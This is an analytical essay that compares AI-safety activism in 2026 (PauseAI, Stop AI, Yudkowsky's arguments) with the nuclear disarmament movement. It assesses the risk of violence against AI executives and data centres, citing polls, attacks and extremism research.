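PauseAI and Stop AI both forbid violence, as the main disarmament groups did. The disarmament movement also had pacifist founders, trained blockaders, support from bishops and legislators, and opponents whose deaths would have changed little. AI activism shares only some of these other features.

| Feature | Disarmament movement | AI activism in late 2026 | Verdict |
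|---|---|---|---|
| Core of principled pacifists | Quakers and war resisters called the first protests | Leaders reject violence, mostly without being pacifists | Missing |
| Training and small face-to-face groups | Standard at the big American blockades | A few close groups, but much of the contact is online | Partly shared |
| Control over who belongs | Strict at some blockades, absent at marches | Codes of conduct, but forums that anyone can join | Missing online |
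| Broad and respectable membership | Churches, doctors, unions and parties | Scientists and technology workers | Partly shared |
| Allies in government | Many legislators | Some, often with narrower aims | Partly shared |
| Hope of a treaty | Rewarded in 1963 and 1987 | A central demand, so far unmet | Shared, but weaker |
| No useful individual target | Replaceable officials, well guarded | Replaceable executives, easier to reach | Shared in fact, less so in appearance |

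### Pacifists, training and open forums

No group like the Quakers founded the movement against advanced AI, though some of its members borrow from pacifists. Trazzi, for instance, told a reporter for Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that Gandhi's fasts had inspired his hunger strike. But he justified the strike by its effect on the company. He thought a one-day protest put no pressure on anyone, and that activists had to come every day and get attention "by actually being annoying". Members of Stop AI liked to cite Chenoweth and Stephan's research on why peaceful campaigns succeed. These are strategic reasons, and they would weaken if the strategy seemed to be failing.

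Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known writer to warn that AI could kill everyone, openly supports the use of force by governments. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) he defends his 2023 proposal in TIME that countries should ban superintelligence and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He distinguishes force that people can foresee and avoid by obeying a known law from force that might come from anyone. Most people accept this distinction when they accept having a police force. His position therefore doesn't justify someone throwing a firebomb, but he can't oppose such an attack on the grounds that killing is always wrong.

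Like most AI activists, most CND supporters were not pacifists. But AI activism lacks a pacifist minority like the one that organised the first protests against nuclear weapons and required participants to be nonviolent. PauseAI's leaders may keep protests nonviolent without being pacifists, since they ban all illegal acts, a stricter rule than the Direct Action Committee would have accepted.

Training is harder to assess. Reporters who covered Stop AI's blockades described police warnings, arrests and citations, but no training like Clamshell's compulsory five-hour sessions. Stop AI is small enough for its members to know one another, and they noticed the change in Kirchner and acted on it, much as an affinity group is supposed to. Few people who fear AI belong to a group like that. PauseAI's Holly Elmore has said that its protests are often very small because people who truly understand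 AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

Much of the contact within the movement takes place on forums. PauseAI's Maxime Fournes told reporters that the group exists to give people "a peaceful, democratic path", and The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn* reports PauseAI's statement that Moreno-Gama had never been a member. His not being a member matters more for judging the group's responsibility than its influence, since he could read and post alongside members for two years without any of them meeting him.

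The disarmament movement could not choose its supporters either. Norman Mayer, for example, handed out leaflets for years without belonging to any group. But a lonely person in 1982 usually had to go to a meeting to find others who shared his fear, and the people there could see what state he was in. People on a forum see only what he types. The forum's one advantage is that it leaves a record that a moderator or the police can read.

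### Respectable supporters and allies in government

Yudkowsky can cite a statement, signed by hundreds of academics along with Nobel laureates and retired admirals, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Technology workers have joined the marches. The Los Angeles Times article *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026) reports that hundreds of people marched to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July 2026, probably more than the nearly 200 who marched in March. One marcher, Hunter Glenn, a copywriter who lost his job soon after his employer adopted AI tools, said he worried more about civilisation than about work.

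The public is also uneasy. In an NBC News poll cited by Fortune (2026), 26 per cent of American voters had a positive view of AI and 46 per cent had a negative one. Activists disagree about whether to recruit from this larger group. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI's American branch, told Transformer that his organisation welcomes anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reason for worrying about AI. The writer Anton Leicht thinks a mass movement would adopt crude slogans and could lead people to associate serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters".

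The disarmament movement's breadth restrained it because bishops, doctors and legislators would have left if campaigners had hurt anyone. AI activists have less broad support to lose. Recruiting more people could give them a similar reason for restraint, but it could also weaken their control over what supporters do, so a bigger movement might be less disciplined in the short run.

People worried about AI had successes inside governments before the marches began. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required some transparency from AI companies, Britain set up an institute to test their models, and advocates helped to write testing requirements into the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Donald Trump later cancelled Biden's order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its law. In August 2025 a network of political funds with more than $100 million began supporting candidates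 who favour the industry.

Activists who oppose data centres have more allies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61 per cent of American adults opposed new data centres in their area in the summer of 2026, up from 49 per cent in a survey that ended in March. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* reports that more than 530 counties and municipalities have restricted or banned them, that New York's governor ordered a one-year pause, and that the governor of Texas froze several projects. Most of these officials are responding to worries about water, electricity and land. They do help the activists, but to someone who fears extinction, their restrictions resemble the victories against single reactors, which did not remove any warheads.

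The two causes sometimes meet. When supporters of a national ban on new data centres asked Yudkowsky for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from another country. They later added a ban on exporting data-centre chips to countries without similar rules, and he was amazed that his advice might have had any effect.

### A treaty, and how long activists will wait for one

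Stop the AI Race wants governments to sign an international treaty, and Callender, the hunger striker at Anthropic, wants the company to lobby for a treaty between two countries. Yudkowsky's organisation has published a draft treaty under which countries would gather the expensive chips that advanced AI needs into a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. He cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent. Inspections and diplomacy slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for decades, although some people in the 1940s and 1950s had thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building a bomb.

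The doubts about such a treaty are familiar from the Cold War. Tom's Hardware points out that training an AI model is hard to see from outside, since it needs only a building full of the right hardware, and that companies expect someone else to carry on if they stop. A reply to Yudkowsky's essay argued that governments have limited dangerous technologies only after a clear demonstration of harm, a frightening confrontation, and a general recognition that nobody could win the race. Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis came before the test ban. If the same must happen with AI, the treaty could come too late in the view of anyone who thinks humanity would not survive the first disaster.

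That argument leaves out the marchers, who had spent about five years turning fallout into a public issue by the time the missile crisis made leaders ready to sign. But it does show a weakness in relying on the hope of a treaty to keep activists peaceful, because a slow method offers less to people who think they have less time. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, finds encouragement in the campaign against the slave trade, which won its main law twenty years after it began. Activists who expect machines more capable than people within a few years do not think they have twenty years. The Freeze campaigners also felt that time was short, but they could reasonably plan for the next two elections.

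### Famous executives who are easy to replace

The disarmament movement opposed governments, while AI activists oppose a few companies whose leaders are celebrities with private houses. This looks like the most dangerous difference between the two movements. Yudkowsky argues that attacking those leaders would be useless.

A superintelligence built anywhere would kill people everywhere, so a ban has to cover every country. No executive can stop the race by leaving it. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google gave up AI research, its researchers and chips would go to other companies. Closing one coal power station keeps some carbon out of the air, and a state abortion ban prevents some abortions, but stopping 5 per cent of AI research would, on this argument, only mean that everyone died slightly later. Violence would also alienate the public and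 politicians, whom the movement needs to pass the ban.

He himself makes the comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that people in 1945 who feared a nuclear war did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove how worried they were because they understood that it would not have solved the problem. The record supports his account of what they did but gives little support to his explanation. Few disarmament campaigners seem to have considered an assassination and rejected it as ineffective. Many would have found the idea repellent or never thought of it.

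The calculation for a murder in 1983 also shows why Yudkowsky needs his second claim, that violence makes a worldwide ban less likely. With eight billion lives at stake, even a tiny net cut in the risk of extinction would outweigh one death, so showing that killing an executive would almost certainly achieve nothing is not enough. Other opponents of violence within the movement add that an attack would help critics discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and lead them to treat AI as a security matter, which would make international cooperation harder.

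Several people who replied to the essay accepted its conclusion but disputed its reasoning. Some said delay is valuable because a few extra months could be enough to pass a law or solve a technical problem. Yudkowsky had compared violence against AI companies to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer. One reader objected that the comparison would not persuade an attacker, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas executives contribute to the danger the attacker fears. Others suggested an attacker might hope to frighten the rest of the industry.

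The objection about delay is the most serious, but it holds only if a killing would cause a delay. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The company plainly valued him, but the work would have continued whether or not he returned.

Readers also questioned Yudkowsky's statement that statistics favour peaceful movements. One who had reviewed the research was 80 per cent confident that violent protest does not work and 90 per cent confident that peaceful protest does, but acknowledged that no good study compares a wholly peaceful movement with one that has a violent fringe. Others thought that researchers would hesitate to publish findings that favour violence, and that victorious rebels tend to play down their own violence. Most of the campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied were trying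 to overthrow governments, so their results do not settle whether peaceful protest works better for a narrower goal.

In their replies, a few readers rejected the link between lawful and justified violence. One noted that England's Parliament fought Charles I in the name of laws that the king was breaking. Another asked what people should do if companies buy enough influence to stop any law from passing. These are fair questions about tyranny, but people still have alternatives to violence in a country where hundreds of counties can ban data centres. One reader also pointed out that people trying to stop AI by force would have to defeat the American and Chinese armed forces, which is much harder than winning a vote.

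Some readers were uneasy that the essay argued at length that violence was useless instead of simply calling it wrong. If uselessness is the only objection, someone who finds a useful act of violence is given no reason to refrain. Yudkowsky rejected that reading and cited one of his older essays, which argues that people should not trust their own conclusion that a good end justifies a terrible act. Others said that murder is evil in this case for the usual reasons, but that saying so would not persuade anyone already planning a murder. The Plowshares activists never had this difficulty, because their objection to killing did not depend on its results.

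The fame of AI executives therefore weakens the comparison less than it first appears to. Someone who shot an abortion doctor could believe that operations would stop the next day, but nobody can sensibly believe that killing the head of an AI company would stop its work. An attacker could still act on that mistaken belief. *Beyond Misuse*, an article published in April 2026 by West Point's counter-terrorism centre, argues that AI creates conditions that have historically come before political violence. Researchers say that the harm an AI system does is hard to blame on any particular person, so angry people turn on whoever is visible. Executives can hire guards, but The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, warns that attackers may then turn to local officials who have none.

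### Opponents who share the fear

Weapons laboratories had dissenters, but the heads of AI companies have gone further in publicly urging restraint than most Cold War officials did. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that Anthropic called for slowing AI development worldwide to avoid "humans losing control over AI systems". On 12 September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step. ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's view. Staff at AI companies also asked for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

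This should help keep protest peaceful. People find it harder to hate opponents who admit they are worried, and activists can hope to win over company staff who share their fear. Kokotajlo and Coxon both left AI companies and then spoke at a rally. The calls for a slower pace also gave activists a specific promise to hold the companies to, as Reagan's offer to cancel the missiles did for European campaigners.

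It could also make people angrier. Reichstadter told Futurism during his 2025 hunger strike that the companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". Trazzi often cites the chief executives' own statements that the risk is real. Someone who thinks a company is making a mistake may try to correct it, but someone who thinks the company knows it may kill his children has a motive closer to that of Paul Hill, who believed he was defending the innocent from people who were killing them deliberately.

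Cold War governments also knew that their weapons could end civilisation, and justified keeping them by arguing that giving them up alone would be more dangerous. AI companies make much the same argument about rivals who would carry on without them. Anti-nuclear protesters heard that argument for forty years without attacking the people who made it. The fear that AI companies share with their critics is therefore a smaller difference from the nuclear case than it seems, though protesters could be more disappointed if companies that have publicly asked for a slower pace do not slow down. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, two months after Amodei's essay, while protesters sat at its door.

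### A young and small movement

The third difference weakens the comparison most. PauseAI dates from 2023, so its peaceful record covers less than four years. The first murder by an American anti-abortion activist came twenty years after the Supreme Court's 1973 decision, so anyone judging that movement by its first four years would have concluded that its members did not kill.

The small number of AI activists also makes their record hard to interpret, and by the standard of West Germany's Red Army Faction, a single alleged attempted murder is alarming. The group had about one underground member for every two million West Germans. Suppose that 100,000 people have taken some part in AI protest or its forums, a guess far above any turnout so far. At the West German rate, the chance that even one of them would be prepared to kill is about one in twenty.

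But attackers need not belong to the groups. In the Annenberg survey, 39 per cent of American adults, or roughly 100 million people, expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade. The West German rate would give about fifty attackers among them. One attacker is a lot for a small movement, though few for a public that size. Moreno-Gama, who posted on the forums but never joined, falls somewhere between the movement and the wider public. The West German rate counts people in an organised underground, so it is only a rough guide to lone attackers in another country.

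Pollsters do not seem to have asked people whether violence against AI companies is justified, so it is unclear how many sympathisers an attacker might find. The nearest figures come from April 2025, when the Network Contagion Research Institute and Rutgers University asked about violence against Elon Musk, then working in Trump's government, and Tesla. RealClearPolling's *Polls Show Rising Number of Americans Justify Political Violence* reports that 48 per cent of left-of-centre respondents thought murdering Musk at least somewhat justified, and 40 per cent of all respondents said the same of destroying a Tesla dealership.

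Those figures are probably much too high. Respondents chose a number from 1 to 7, where only 1 meant "not at all justified", so someone who picked 2 out of caution or irritation may have counted as a supporter. About 11 per cent of the left-of-centre group chose 7 for Musk. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from a democracy institute at Ohio State University, reports that far fewer people support political violence when an interviewer asks them to explain their answers. Musk was also hated for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. The polls suggest that more than a handful of people approve of violence, but they do not show how many would approve of it for this cause.

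### Other people who attack technology

Researchers had warned of violence against AI companies before the attack on Altman's home. In *Anti-tech extremism* (Combs, 2025), Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath predicted that job losses and other effects of AI would encourage anarchists and environmental extremists. He studies what he calls anti-technology extremism, the belief that technology is a single system that threatens humanity and that people must destroy it.

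*War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes two kinds of target. Some attackers go after infrastructure, hoping to bring down the system that depends on it. Vulkangruppe, a German anarchist network, has carried out at least 13 such attacks since 2011, including one on power cables in Berlin in January 2026 that cut electricity to 45,000 homes. In November 2025, anarchists set fire to a construction site for an AI data centre at Meudon in France. Other attackers go after people, partly to set an example. Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, a Latin American network, claimed 48 attacks, including the murder of a nanotechnology researcher in Mexico in 2011.

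These people resemble the anarchists who shot the head of a reactor company in 2012 far more than they resemble PauseAI. They want to get rid of industrial technology, while most activists who fear extinction want to stop one kind of AI, and many of them work with computers. Grouping the two together would repeat the mistake of blaming the disarmament movement for fights at reactor sites. Lubrano warns against treating critics of AI as extremists. But the two groups can share targets and arguments, and someone convinced by activists that AI will kill everyone can get ideas about what to attack from opponents of industrial technology.

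*A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) describes the attack on Altman as one step in a "quiet escalation". The evidence for a rise consists mostly of examples. Lubrano acknowledges that nobody has compiled a full database of such attacks and that existing ones often file them under anarchism or environmentalism. More examples may partly reflect more attention. The National (2026) also reports a foiled plan to attack a fighting event at the White House in June, for which the Justice Department listed opposition to data centres as one of several motives. Cases with such mixed motives are hard to assign to any movement.

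### Whether warnings of extinction breed violence

After the firebombing, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that irresponsible talk about AI had consequences. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) suggested that describing AI in apocalyptic terms might now be "dangerous in itself", because unstable people could take it as a call to arms. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* also blamed the movement for the later shooting near Altman's house, although nobody had established why the gun was fired.

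Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, makes the most careful version of the case, arguing that people who think the end of the world is near accept more risk and feel less bound by ordinary moral rules. Islamic State used visions of the last days to recruit fighters, and white supremacists have attacked power stations to hasten society's collapse. Among people who feared AI, she cites Moreno-Gama and the Zizians, a small group around Ziz LaSota. The group split from the Rationalists, an online community interested in technology and philosophy. LaSota came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence, and investigators have linked the group to six deaths.

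The Zizians are the most troubling case for the view that fear of extinction is harmless, but the group's isolation and its members' quarrels with the people around them probably explain more of the killing than their views on AI do. The dead included a landlord in California and a US Border Patrol agent, and none died in an attack on an AI company.

Critics of the industry reply that its own leaders spread these warnings. Gizmodo called the warnings partly a sales tactic and noted that executives had testified to Congress about how frightening AI was before telling everyone else to calm down. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* agreed with Altman's plea for calmer language but shared that misgiving. The reply works well against Lehane but poorly against Abrams, who blames executives first. Hypocrisy among those who object to the warnings also does not make the warnings any safer.

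Yudkowsky answers the charge differently. He argues that whether someone could use a belief to justify violence has no bearing on whether it is true, so critics who think AI is safe need to show that it is. He also thinks that a movement's leaders can only ask their followers to behave, and that society should not stop discussing a serious danger because an unstable person may overhear. He is right that a belief can be true even if someone uses it to justify violence, but people can state a true warning more or less carefully. Abrams accepts that companies must be open about the risks, and she quotes Amodei's own advice to discuss them in a "sober, fact-based" way.

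Abrams's evidence also gives a reason to doubt that apocalyptic belief alone causes much violence. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times, and hardly any of them attacked anyone. The disarmament movement is a larger test. Scientists, bishops and bestselling authors told the public for decades that it might be about to die, and the people who took them most seriously protested by blocking roads. Those warnings usually came from people who thought murder was unthinkable and who suggested something to do, such as marching, voting or making a phone call. A young man who reads a warning about AI alone at his computer may encounter neither a suggested action nor people who reject murder.

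PauseAI and several researchers argue that peaceful outlets prevent violence. Lubrano thinks that ignoring or repressing people's worries about technology could push more of them towards extremism. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, observes that many residents of Ron Gibson's district in Indianapolis loudly opposed the data centre he had supported, and that only one person fired at his house. The outlet theory would explain this, but so would the general rarity of political violence. Moreno-Gama's case is evidence against the strongest form of the theory, because he had found two groups that offered him peaceful ways to act. Both told him that violence was forbidden, and prosecutors say he went to Altman's house anyway.
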